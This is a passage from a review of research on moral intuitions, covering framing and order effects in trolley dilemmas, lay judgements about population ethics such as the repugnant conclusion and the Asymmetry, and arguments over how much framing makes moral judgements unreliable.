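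Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage in the disease problem. The results may differ because they compared philosophers with other highly educated academics, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. If so, the advantage may come from education in general. Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers may resist some irrelevant features better than others, and that only experiments can show which ones.

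Moral philosophers could also be swayed by arguments that another philosopher designed to shift people's judgments. Peter Unger claimed that people would stop objecting to pushing the heavy man if the story included extra, irrelevant options. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested this and found that the extra options raised ratings for the push, and that moral philosophers were no less susceptible than laypeople.

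### What reflection changed

Reflection could move the average answer, for example by making people more willing to sacrifice one person, or it could make people less sensitive to the wording. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another. If 50% and 30% approve after reflection, the average has fallen by 10 points, but the gap between the wordings is still 20 points. If 51% and 49% approve, the average is unchanged and the framing effect has almost disappeared.

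A study therefore needs both wordings, each with and without reflection. The figure of interest is:

change in sensitivity = gap between wordings with reflection − gap between wordings without it

A study that uses only one wording can show that reflection changes people's answers, but not that it makes them steadier across wordings. Likewise, a study that presents the cases in only one order can't show that reflection reduces order effects.

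Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes answers steadier in a 2015 experiment. They told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond if the case were different or described in another way. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They took the instructions seriously enough to spend about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

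People who had reflected rated Push and Drop as somewhat worse on average, but their ratings of Switch did not reliably change. Of those who had reflected, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of people given no special instructions. Reflection here increased disapproval of two sacrifices that would save more lives, whereas Hamblen and colleagues suggested that it makes judgements more utilitarian.

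Reflection did not detectably reduce sensitivity to order or wording in philosophers or the other academics. Nearly 1,400 people rated Switch, enough that, by a rough calculation, the researchers would very probably have noticed if reflection had halved the order effect.

The evidence about the general public is less direct. Even the non-philosophers in this experiment had graduate degrees, and they may already have been thinking carefully without instructions. Rehren's null result for open-minded thinking comes from a broader group, but it is based on a personality score, which doesn't show what happens when people are made to stop and think.

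The participants also reflected alone, for a minute or two, with the case in front of them. Someone who has just judged Push will probably still have it in mind while thinking about Switch, so they may spend the extra time finding reasons for a verdict that the order has already influenced. Discussion might help more if it brought together people who had seen the cases in different orders, since each could question what the others took for granted. But it might also lead everyone to agree with the most confident speaker, making their answers more alike but no less dependent on how the case was presented.

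Practice alone may not help because people rarely get clear correction on their moral judgements. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, argue that moral expertise is unlikely to reach a high standard without accurate feedback. A chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game, but a philosopher can misjudge Switch for decades without any comparable sign of error. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where reflection did not. Trainers could at least show people where their answers changed with the wording, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

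## How do people judge population-ethics cases, and does the presentation matter?

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Better questions might stop people's answers from changing with the wording or the day. But even someone whose answers never change can hold a set of judgements that no single ranking of the outcomes satisfies.

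### The repugnant conclusion and mere addition

Suppose we score how well a person's life goes, where 100 is excellent, 0 is neutral, and anything below 0 is worse than no life at all. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of these scores. A thousand people at 100 total 100,000, while 200,000 people at 1 total 200,000, so totalism ranks the second population higher, although its members' lives are barely worth living. More generally, totalism implies that for any population with excellent lives, some huge population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) established the modern field, called this the repugnant conclusion.

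Giving up totalism doesn't remove the difficulty. Parfit also described an argument that starts from "mere addition", which means adding people whose lives are worth living and whose existence affects nobody else. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. In the first outcome, 1,000 people live at 100.
2. The second outcome adds another 1,000 people, who live at 50. Their lives are good, and the two groups never meet. It is hard to see how these extra lives could make the outcome worse.
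3. In the third outcome, the same 2,000 people all live at 80. The better-off half has lost 20 points each, and the worse-off half has gained 30. The total has risen from 150,000 to 160,000, the average has risen from 75 to 80, and the inequality has gone, so this looks like an improvement.

If the second outcome is at least as good as the first and the third is better than the second, then 2,000 people at 80 are better than 1,000 people at 100. We can repeat the same steps by adding another 2,000 people at 40 and moving everyone to 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth.

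| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 33 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 11 |
| 21 | about 2.1 billion | 0.9 |

After 21 rounds, the argument reaches the repugnant conclusion without relying on the assumption that only totals matter. Anyone who wants to avoid it has to deny that adding good lives without harming anyone makes nothing worse, deny that the third outcome is better than the second, deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, or hold that the first two outcomes cannot be compared, so that the second is neither worse than the first nor at least as good. Each of these positions has defenders and drawbacks. A person could answer every question in a survey the same way ten times, even if those answers could not all be true together.

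### Every ranking gives something up

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that the trouble goes beyond one clever argument. The theorem starts from three modest conditions on a ranking of populations:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
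- For some large enough number, adding that many people with excellent lives plus one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are barely good.

Any ranking that meets all three conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome results. The first is the repugnant conclusion. The second is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with a lower average. The third is the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

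Averagism, which ranks populations by average welfare, leads to the sadistic conclusion. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100, adding one tormented person at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 95.5. Averagism therefore ranks adding the tormented person above adding 100 people with good lives.

The intuition of neutrality, the idea that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, faces a similar conflict. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being level of 50, or the same child with a level of 90. If neutrality makes both outcomes with the child exactly as good as the childless one, they must be as good as each other. But the child is better off at 90, and nobody is worse off. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, points out that John Broome proved a general result of this kind. If a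 complete and consistent ranking counts an outcome as better when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, it has to take account of how well possible people would live, even when all of them would live very well.

Eckersley (2019) applied these theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. An objective function assigns a number to each outcome and so ranks them all, and any such ranking will violate at least one strong moral intuition. Eckersley argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in this strict sense. He explores two alternatives: a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and a probability distribution over several complete rankings.

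Violating an intuition may do no harm if the intuition is wrong, but somebody still has to decide which intuition to drop, and people's answers to the separate cases don't settle that. Eckersley's alternatives postpone that decision, because a system that leaves two outcomes unranked may still have to choose between them.

### How many happy people outweigh the unhappy?

Philosophers have mostly tested these principles against their own intuitions and those of other philosophers. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2021), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues studied what laypeople think, using nine online experiments with 5,776 people in the United States.

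The first experiment described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom were always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, while the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive", meaning better to exist than not. The average answer was 76%. Other participants answered the same question about the share of each person's life spent happy, and their average was 75%.

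Torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later version, the researchers described both kinds of experience as mild and exactly equal in intensity, and excluded the few people who would not accept this. The average fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, which means many participants gave happiness and suffering equal weight, while higher answers from others raised the average.

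It is doubtful that these percentages measure how people trade off happiness against suffering. Another experiment used a scale from −100 to +100 and combined extreme or mild happiness with extreme or mild suffering. If "mild" means about 1 on that scale, equal weighting implies that about 1% of people would need to be happy when the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, and about 99% in the opposite case. The average answers were 62% and 82%. Participants responded to intensity, but far less than simple weighing would require, perhaps because a world in which most people are unhappy doesn't sound "overall positive", however slight their unhappiness.

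The form of the question may also have produced the extra weight on suffering. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, suggests asking how many people would have to be unhappy for the world to be overall negative (quoted in Reinstein's summary of the reviews). If suffering really counts for more, about 40% should be enough in the equal-intensity version. But if people want a clear majority before they call a world either positive or negative, the answer will be about 60%, and the apparent extra weight on suffering will disappear. Caviola and colleagues mention that the ratio could depend heavily on the framing in their preliminary studies. Participants also required more happiness when asked whether they would press a button to create the world.

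### One more person

Participants no longer weighed suffering more heavily than happiness when the question was about adding someone. They imagined a world of one million people at happiness level 0 and rated how much better or worse adding one person would make it, from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). Adding a person at +100 got an average rating of 5.06 and adding a person at −100 got 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. The order in which the two people were presented made no significant difference. Adding a person at 0 got 4.23, slightly above the midpoint.

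These averages conflict with the intuition of neutrality and with the Asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create people with bad lives but no reason to create people with good ones. Bruers has only "weak confidence" in that result because he expects such views to depend on which other populations are available.

The size of the starting population clearly affected people's judgments. A new group judged adding one person either to an empty world or to a world with ten billion people at 0.

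| Person added | Empty world | World of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| At +100 | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| At −100 | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The new person adds or subtracts the same 100 points of welfare in both worlds, so a strict totalist should give the same rating in each. A strict averagist should see a large change in the empty world and almost none in the full one, where ten billion people already exist and the average moves by a hundred-millionth of a point. Participants' answers fall between these two predictions. Some participants may believe that each additional person counts for less when many people already exist, while others may just find one person among ten billion hard to notice.

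Few people seemed confused by the task. In this experiment, fewer than 2% chose the option "This question doesn't make sense to me / I don't know". However, Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that this option doesn't suit someone who understands the question but thinks the two outcomes can't be compared.

### Averages, totals and a change of mind

In four further experiments, participants compared civilisations that would last for millions of years. They read that each civilisation would have several Earth-like planets, so overpopulation and scarce resources would not be a problem. When two civilisations had the same total happiness, for example 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, participants strongly preferred the one with the higher average. Only 47% could say afterwards that the totals were equal. The second Unjournal reviewer thinks such errors suggest that some of the answers may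 be close to random. But participants who got all the calculations right had the same preference, so poor arithmetic can't explain it.

To see how people trade average happiness against total happiness, Caviola and colleagues offered participants a choice between 1,000 people at +100 and various larger, less happy populations. They told half the participants to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to think "long and hard". In the table, 1 means "definitely" the smaller population, 4 means equally good and 7 means "definitely" the larger one.

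| Alternative to 1,000 people at +100 | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People accepted a small drop in average welfare for a hundredfold increase in numbers, but not a drop to 50. The repugnant conclusion would require accepting a drop to about 1. Caviola and colleagues didn't test that case, but they reasonably infer that most people would reject it.

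The last experiment comes close to testing the mere addition step. Participants chose between 1,000 people at +100 and a population that added another 1,000 at +10, +50 or +90, with the two groups living too far apart ever to meet. When the extra people were at +50, as in step 2 of the argument above, gut-reaction ratings averaged 3.11, which favours leaving them out. With reflection, the average was 3.86, not reliably different from indifference. Many participants would therefore have rejected the argument's first step.

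But the same participants gave the opposite answer when asked in general how good or bad it is for happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average. Their average rating was 4.85 out of 7, on the good side of the scale. The conflict was starker for unhappy populations. Participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first thousand, although they said in general that adding such people would be bad. In the unhappy condition, 35% of participants gave a totalist answer to the general question but an averagist answer to the concrete cases, compared with 27% in the happy condition.

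One possible reason is that people who see two populations side by side ask themselves which they would rather belong to. Someone who will be one of the inhabitants, without knowing which, has better prospects in a world where half the lives are at −90 than in one where all are at −100. This reasoning is sensible, but it answers a different question from the one asked. Caviola and colleagues similarly suggest that people may treat the distribution like a single person's life. This fits their finding that people gave nearly the same percentages for populations and for lifetimes.

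In both of these experiments, participants told to reflect gave more totalist answers than those told to answer quickly. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation. There was no group without instructions, so the instruction to answer quickly may have made people more averagist while the instruction to reflect changed nothing. The reflection instructions also warned participants not to follow their gut reaction "blindly", which may have suggested that they ought to change it. Both experiments used only one wording, so they can't show whether reflection reduces framing effects.

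The averages also hide disagreement. The second reviewer objects that an average of different moral positions need not be anybody's view. Caviola and colleagues address this kind of worry by counting how many participants chose each end of the scale. When the extra people were at ±10, 40% chose the averagist end and 7% chose the totalist end. The researchers take this as evidence that most people mix the two principles. But the ends of the scale mean "much better", so a convinced averagist who thinks the difference is small would choose 2 or 3. The count therefore can't distinguish people with a mixed view from those who hold only one principle but see a small difference.

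### Should the couple have another child?

*Making people happy or making happy people* (Spears, 2017) studied population ethics through more ordinary decisions. Some questions concerned populations that differed in size and average income, and others asked people to rank populations directly. Increasing a population's size made people more likely to choose it, on average, but the answers depended on the details of the question. According to figures from the study reported by Caviola and colleagues, 46% of participants ranked "many more" than ten billion people above ten billion when everybody would have excellent lives, and 35% did when everybody would have good lives. When everybody would have bad lives, 69% ranked the smaller population higher. Participants' comments suggest that worries about overpopulation affected the answers.

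The 2019 paper tested the Asymmetry with a story about a happy couple who have two children and can't decide whether to have a third. Participants read a list of possible facts, including that the child would have "an especially good and happy life" or an especially bad one, and said whether each fact was an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. Aaron (2022) reports in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that in two surveys of 232 and 186 people, about 75% counted the good life in favour and the bad life against. Only 13% and 15% gave the answers that match the Asymmetry.

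Presentation changed these answers in several ways. People who judged the good life before the bad one were more likely to support the Asymmetry. This order effect appeared mainly, or only, among people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. Spears thinks seeing the bad life first leads people to compare the two cases before they judge the good one. A wish to appear consistent would shift answers in the same direction, and may also cause some order effects in trolley cases.

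In another experiment, each participant judged a single possible child, whose quality of life Spears set at random between 0 and 10. Half took the reflection test first. At the highest quality of life, about 56% of those who had taken the test counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child, compared with about 38% of the others. These percentages are rough, because Aaron read them off a graph and the 239 participants were spread over eleven levels. It is also unclear whether the test made people reflect or just primed them to think about arithmetic.

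Aaron noticed a larger discrepancy that Spears had not discussed. Across the two groups combined, at most about 47% counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child, compared with 75% in the first surveys. In those surveys, people read that the life would be full of joy and judged it alongside a life of suffering. In the later one, they saw only a number, with nothing to compare it with. Landy and colleagues found that judgments of sacrificial dilemmas also depended on whether people judged cases singly or together. But between these surveys the description changed as well, so we can't tell from the data which change mattered.

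Aaron also argues that the 75% figure is misleading, because the prospect of a good life can matter without being a reason to create someone. It might reassure parents who fear that the child will be ill, or weaken a reason against having the child without counting in favour. Participants who thought this way had only three options, and "in favour" was the closest.

The objection that a happy child would bring joy to the rest of the family is weaker. Spears ran a version which stated that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and reports that it made no difference. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, support for having the child at the highest quality of life was higher in that version, at 53% compared with 41%. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know that everyone else would be equally well off, which seems a strained reading. The other objections, about reassurance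 and weakened reasons, still need to be tested with new questions. A published response, *Reply to Aaron*, makes the theoretical point that the Asymmetry is compatible with each of several attractive principles separately but conflicts with some combinations of them.

### What does a life barely worth living look like?

Readers of the repugnant conclusion have to imagine for themselves what a life just above neutral is like, which is harder than understanding a death in Switch, and many get it wrong. In Caviola and colleagues' experiment about a hypothetical population of 1,000 people at level +100, 159 of the 622 recruits failed a question about how someone at level 0 would feel, although they had just read that such a person feels neither good nor bad. 96 of them thought the person would be extremely unhappy.

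The researchers excluded them and found the same pattern with them included. But all the happy populations in that experiment were at +50 or above, where the location of zero matters less. It matters far more in the repugnant conclusion, where the lives in the larger population are barely above zero. Someone who thinks that 0 means misery will picture billions of miserable people at +1, so their refusal to call that population better is not evidence about whether many slightly good lives can outweigh a few excellent ones.

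People who understand the scale may still imagine different lives. A life could be barely worth living because it is dull throughout, or because great joys only just outweigh great sufferings. In an informal poll, a blogger asked readers about a variant in which the large population had lives of the second kind and also lasted much longer. 21% thought this variant about as crazy as the original. Everyone else who compared the two found the variant much easier to accept, and 57% called it quite sensible or better. Fewer than 4% of the post's viewers voted, and the variant changed several features at once, so the poll is only weak evidence. If the difference is real, people resist the original partly because they imagine dreary lives, even though dreariness isn't part of the definition.

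The set of alternatives may also affect people's judgments. Bruers asks whether people who prefer one population to another would still do so if a third became available. The mere addition argument has this structure. Someone choosing only between a population of 1,000 and the same population plus 1,000 people at welfare level 50 may see nothing wrong with adding the extra people. If a third option would let all 2,000 live at level 80, choosing the unequal outcome looks worse, and the person may go back to preferring the original thousand. Some philosophers who defend the Asymmetry accept that the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. For a survey, this would mean that an answer given with two options does not predict the answer given with three.

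There is little direct evidence on most of these possibilities. Reinstein looked for studies that followed up Caviola and colleagues' work and found none. Neither their experiments nor Spears's surveys on the Asymmetry retested people on the same question, so they provide no figures comparable to the retest figures for sacrificial dilemmas.

### Can anyone imagine ten billion people?

Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we should not trust our intuitions about very large numbers, because we have no intuitive grasp of them. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses a similar argument to defend the repugnant conclusion. Past a certain point, large numbers feel much the same, so people picture a billion barely good lives and a trillion of them in roughly the same way. They may also underestimate how much a tiny benefit adds up to when enough people receive it. In one survey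 that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

If this is right, people should distrust their reaction to the final population in the mere addition argument and trust the steps more, the first of which involves only 2,000 people. This worry is separate from the general one about whether cases so remote from ordinary life should count at all.

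One reply is that the reaction doesn't need large numbers. Participants preferred 1,000 people at +100 to 100,000 at +50, and 100,000 people fit into a large stadium. Another reply is that someone may believe that no number of mediocre lives could make up for the loss of excellent ones. Failing to imagine the number precisely would hinder this person no more than it would hinder someone who thinks that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. Huemer can answer that people arrive at such principles by thinking about cases, and that the cases may have misled them. His opponents can respond that the steps may also mislead people, since a small error in each of 21 rounds could add up to a large one.

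Caviola and colleagues' data partly test whether people can feel the difference between large populations. Raising the larger population from 100,000 to a billion at a happiness level of +50 multiplied its total happiness by 10,000, but moved the average gut reaction only from 2.71 to 2.91. That fits an inability to feel the difference, but it also fits the researchers' suggestion that people have a minimum acceptable average, below which adding more people doesn't help. For unhappy populations, the same increase moved ratings further towards totalism, from 3.12 to 3.80, which seems to show that people can respond to large numbers when they think the numbers matter.

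Another of the experiments suggests a different explanation. Participants chose between civilisations of different sizes in which everyone was equally happy, equally unhappy or exactly neutral. They answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger).

| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Happy minus neutral | Neutral minus unhappy |
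|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

As the populations grew, the preference for the larger civilisation of happy people faded and then reversed, while the preference for the smaller civilisation of unhappy people grew stronger. Participants also turned against large civilisations of neutral people, perhaps because they still worried about crowding, as some said in their comments. The results for happy and unhappy people therefore don't by themselves show that large numbers matter only when people suffer. The last two columns roughly remove this dislike of size by comparing each answer with the one for neutral lives. From the first row to the last, the remaining effect of happiness halves and the effect of unhappiness falls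 by more than a quarter.

Unhappiness still matters more than happiness at every population size, but both influence people's judgments less as the numbers grow, even though the number of extra lives at stake is a million times larger in the last row than in the first. Broome and Huemer would expect this, but the same pattern would appear if people deliberately gave each additional life less weight, which would not be a mistake about the numbers.

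## How much change would make moral judgements unreliable?

Philosophers have mostly treated framing effects as a problem about justification. Someone thinks about Switch, and turning the trolley just seems right. May they believe that it is right on that basis alone? Moral intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified in this way, without support from other beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against them in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), where an intuition is a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from anything else. Demaree-Cotton quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

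1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then those intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.
2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. Therefore, our moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without confirmation by inference.

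The conclusion is only that the intuitions are not justified on their own. They may still be true, and people may be able to justify them by inferring them from their other beliefs.

The second premise relies on finding mistakes through inconsistent judgements. Suppose someone would call turning the trolley wrong when it is described as killing one person, but not wrong when it is described as saving five. The act is the same in both cases, so a critic can know that at least one of the judgements is false without knowing which.

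Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but thinks that the second is too strong. Our eyes sometimes mislead us about distant objects, and we are still justified in believing most of what we see. So framing makes moral intuitions unreliable only if frames are sufficiently likely to determine them, rather than just influence them. A frame determines a belief, she says, when the person would have formed an inconsistent belief if nothing but the frame had changed. The third premise then has to be that frames are sufficiently likely to determine moral intuitions in many circumstances, and whether that is true depends on numbers that Sinnott-Armstrong had not worked out.

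### The chance that a frame decided the answer

Demaree-Cotton gets the numbers by subtraction, as in her example of Haidt and Baron's used-car story. Of the people who judged the stranger first, 88% thought lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend first. The difference is 22 points, so she says there is a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's judgement and a 78% chance that it did not.

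Demaree-Cotton repeated this for 30 statistically significant framing effects. The share of people who would have judged the same way under the other frame ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 79.8%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to think it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and a 20% chance of being determined by a frame is well below that. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to say that 80% is good enough for a belief to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it, though she admits she is not very sure where the threshold should be.

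She also thinks 80% is probably too low for moral judgements in general. Most of her cases are dilemmas, on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold an attitude strongly. She considers the objection that a real decision may come with several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of deciding a judgement, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. But frames can also push in opposite directions, and she knew of no research on how they combine.

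The 20% and the 45% are not directly comparable, because the 20% is the share of judgements decided by the frame and the 45% is a chance of error. A person whose yes-or-no answer depends on the frame is wrong under one frame and right under the other. If both frames are equally common, and frames decide 20% of judgements, they make about 10% of judgements wrong. The remaining 80% could all be true or all be false, since people can be consistently mistaken, as Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*. Framing effects of this size are therefore compatible with any error rate from 10% to 90%.

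By the same arithmetic, framing effects could establish an error rate of 45% only if 90% of judgements changed with the frame. No result in Demaree-Cotton's table is close to 90%, so showing that moral intuitions are wrong almost half the time would require other evidence as well.

### What group percentages leave open

The subtraction also assumes that everyone who changes their answer changes it in the same direction. If changing the order makes 30 people in 100 drop a judgement and eight others adopt it, the group percentage falls by only 22 points, although 38 people have changed their answers. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this assumption in an aside, saying she expects that people who gave the answer their frame discourages would have given it under the other frame too.

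Imagine 100 people like Haidt and Baron's participants, and suppose we knew how each of them would answer in both orders. Let *b* be the number who would rate lying to the friend as worse only if they judged the stranger first, and *c* the number who would do so only if they judged the friend first. Everyone else gives the same answer either way. Switching from the stranger-first order to the friend-first order loses the *b* people and gains the *c* people, so:

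b − c = 88 − 66 = 22

The number of people who would change is *b* + *c*, which equals 22 + 2*c*. At least 22 people change, because *c* can't be less than 0. The *c* people don't rate lying to the friend as worse when the stranger comes first. Only 12 people in 100 answer that way, so *c* can't be more than 12. If it is 12, *b* is 34, and 46 people change. The experiment would report 88% and 66% whether 22 or 46 people changed.

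For any two percentages p and q, the smallest percentage of people whose judgement could change is the difference between them, and the largest is p + q or 200 − p − q, whichever is smaller. The next table gives these limits for some of the order effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, ignoring uncertainty from small samples.

| Judgement | Percentage in each order | Fewest who would change | Most who could change |
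|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88 and 66 | 22% | 46% |
| A harmful act is worse than an omission (Haidt and Baron) | 80 and 50 | 30% | 70% |
| Turning the trolley in Switch is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94 and 78 | 16% | 28% |
| The agent should not turn the trolley in Switch (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 32 and 68 | 36% | 100% |
| Pushing the man in Footbridge is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 46 and 48 | 2% | 94% |

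The range is narrow when nearly everyone agrees and very wide when opinion is split. The percentages in the Footbridge row show only that order seems to make no difference to the average, although researchers have described judgements about Footbridge as immune to order effects. The percentages would be the same if order changed almost everybody's mind, half in one direction and half in the other.

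The true figures are probably below the top of these ranges, but it is quite likely that some people move against the frame. After rating the lie to the friend, one participant may give the lie to the stranger the same rating to be consistent, while another may rate it less harshly to mark the contrast. McDonald and colleagues object more generally that a difference between groups is not the chance that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgement. The subtraction errs on the low side, because each of Demaree-Cotton's figures is the lowest value that the group results allow. However, she averaged only statistically significant effects, which makes frames look more powerful than they are, and the meta-analysis found that the average valence effect fell by more than half after a correction for missing studies. It is hard to say which error is larger.

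Even if nobody moves against the frame, as Demaree-Cotton assumes, the 22% is an average over people who differ widely in how likely they are to change their answer. Among those who judged the friend first, 34 in 100 said that lying to the friend was no worse. On her assumption, 22 of those 34, or 65%, would have said the opposite in the other order, while none of the 66 who called it worse would have changed. She uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are in. A researcher does know, and has good reason to trust an answer that goes against the frame more than one that goes along with it.

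The averages also don't show how framing effects are spread across people. Frames might decide a fifth of each person's judgements, or all the judgements of a fifth of people and none of anyone else's. Demaree-Cotton suspects the real pattern is somewhere in between, with some people more susceptible to some frames.

### Showing both versions to the same people

The obvious way to narrow the range is to give the same people both versions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of moral framing effect. They argue that comparisons between groups can't by themselves give an accurate estimate of how far frames change moral judgements, or settle what framing effects imply about reliability. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, a more cautious claim than the "many circumstances" of the 2008 argument.

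A study of framing effects needs a baseline for how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. When Rehren asked people about the same dilemmas in the same words a week apart, 14% of the answers switched sides. If 25% of people switch sides between two different wordings, it would be a mistake to attribute all of those switches to the wording.

The correction isn't a simple subtraction either, since a random change can hide a framing effect as well as imitate one. Let *f* be the share of people whose usual answer depends on the wording, and *r* the chance that someone's answer changes sides between two occasions for unrelated reasons. People whose usual answer depends on the wording then switch unless a random change cancels the effect, and everyone else switches only by chance:

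share who switch = f × (1 − r) + (1 − f) × r

With r = 0.14 and 25% switching, *f* is about 0.15, so the wording would matter for about 15% of people rather than 25%. If only 14% had switched, the wording would have had no detectable effect.

Researchers can measure *r* by randomly assigning some participants to see the same wording twice, with the same interval between sessions. But people who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, and they are more likely to recognise it when the wording hasn't changed. The baseline would then be too low, and researchers would attribute some random changes to the wording. A longer interval gives people more time to forget, but also more time to change their minds for good reasons.

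### Small effects and weaker convictions

The philosopher Joshua May defends moral beliefs on much the same grounds as Demaree-Cotton. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) summarise his view as being that framing effects don't undermine moral beliefs because they affect only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues reply that his estimates of the extent of the effects are wrong, and that framing effects would be a problem even if the estimates were right.

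One reason to agree with the second part of the reply is that people usually can't tell which of their judgements are in the unreliable minority. If one banknote in five were counterfeit and the fakes looked real, shopkeepers would check every note, though most were genuine. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues say that some unreliability may be acceptable when errors do little harm but not when they could break apart families and friendships. Experiments can't settle how much unreliability is acceptable.

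Demaree-Cotton suggests that the direction of the errors may matter too. In the trolley studies, order effects tend to make people stricter about acts that most people allow, and perhaps we can tolerate more unreliability if it never leads us to permit something wrong. But being too strict can also do harm in these cases. If turning the trolley is permissible, a bystander who wrongly believes it isn't lets five people die instead of one.

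Andow argues that even if people's yes-or-no verdicts are stable enough, framing effects would still be a problem because they can change how strongly someone holds a view. Two people may agree that it is wrong to claim state benefits without being entitled to them and that the state should support people with disabilities. If one feels strongly about fraud and the other about support, they will probably design different benefits systems. A frame that temporarily makes one conviction feel stronger could change the conclusion a person reaches without reversing either verdict.

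This is plausible, but Andow's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He relies mainly on Wiegmann and colleagues' trolley cases, which people answered on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. The average for Switch was 4.08 in one order and 2.68 in the other, on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the same is true of two of the other three cases he lists. In the remaining case, where the agent can open a trapdoor, the averages were 3.24 and 2.12, both on the disapproving side, but the share of people who said the agent should not act rose from 52% to 80%. Much of the change in the average could therefore come from people who reversed their verdicts. To isolate changes in how strongly people hold a verdict, a study would have to show the same people both versions and look at those who stayed on the same side.

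### From a threshold to odds

Intuitionists and their critics need a threshold because they disagree about a yes-or-no question, whether a belief is justified without inference. A researcher who treats answers as evidence of values is already making inferences, for example from "Anna says he should not push the man" to "Anna objects to using people as tools". Such an inference shouldn't rest on a single answer if other evidence is available, so Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion, even if it is correct, only requires the researcher to do what they should be doing anyway. The researcher still needs to know how much each answer should count.

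Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Suppose that Anna has a settled view about whether the man should be pushed, meaning the view she would keep returning to, and that her answer on any occasion matches it 80% of the time. If she says "no", the odds that her settled view is "no" change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of "no" if her view is "no") / (chance of "no" if her view is "yes")

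The fraction is 0.8 / 0.2, so her answer multiplies the odds by 4. If both views seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that her view is "no" become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A second, independent "no" multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If her second answer is "yes", it cancels the first and the odds are even again. If the probability that her view was "no" started at 10% instead, one "no" would raise it to 31% and two would raise it to 64%.

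The 80% in this example differs from Demaree-Cotton's 80%, which is the share of people who would give the same answer under another frame. Someone could give the same answer under both frames and still misreport their view, for example to avoid looking callous.

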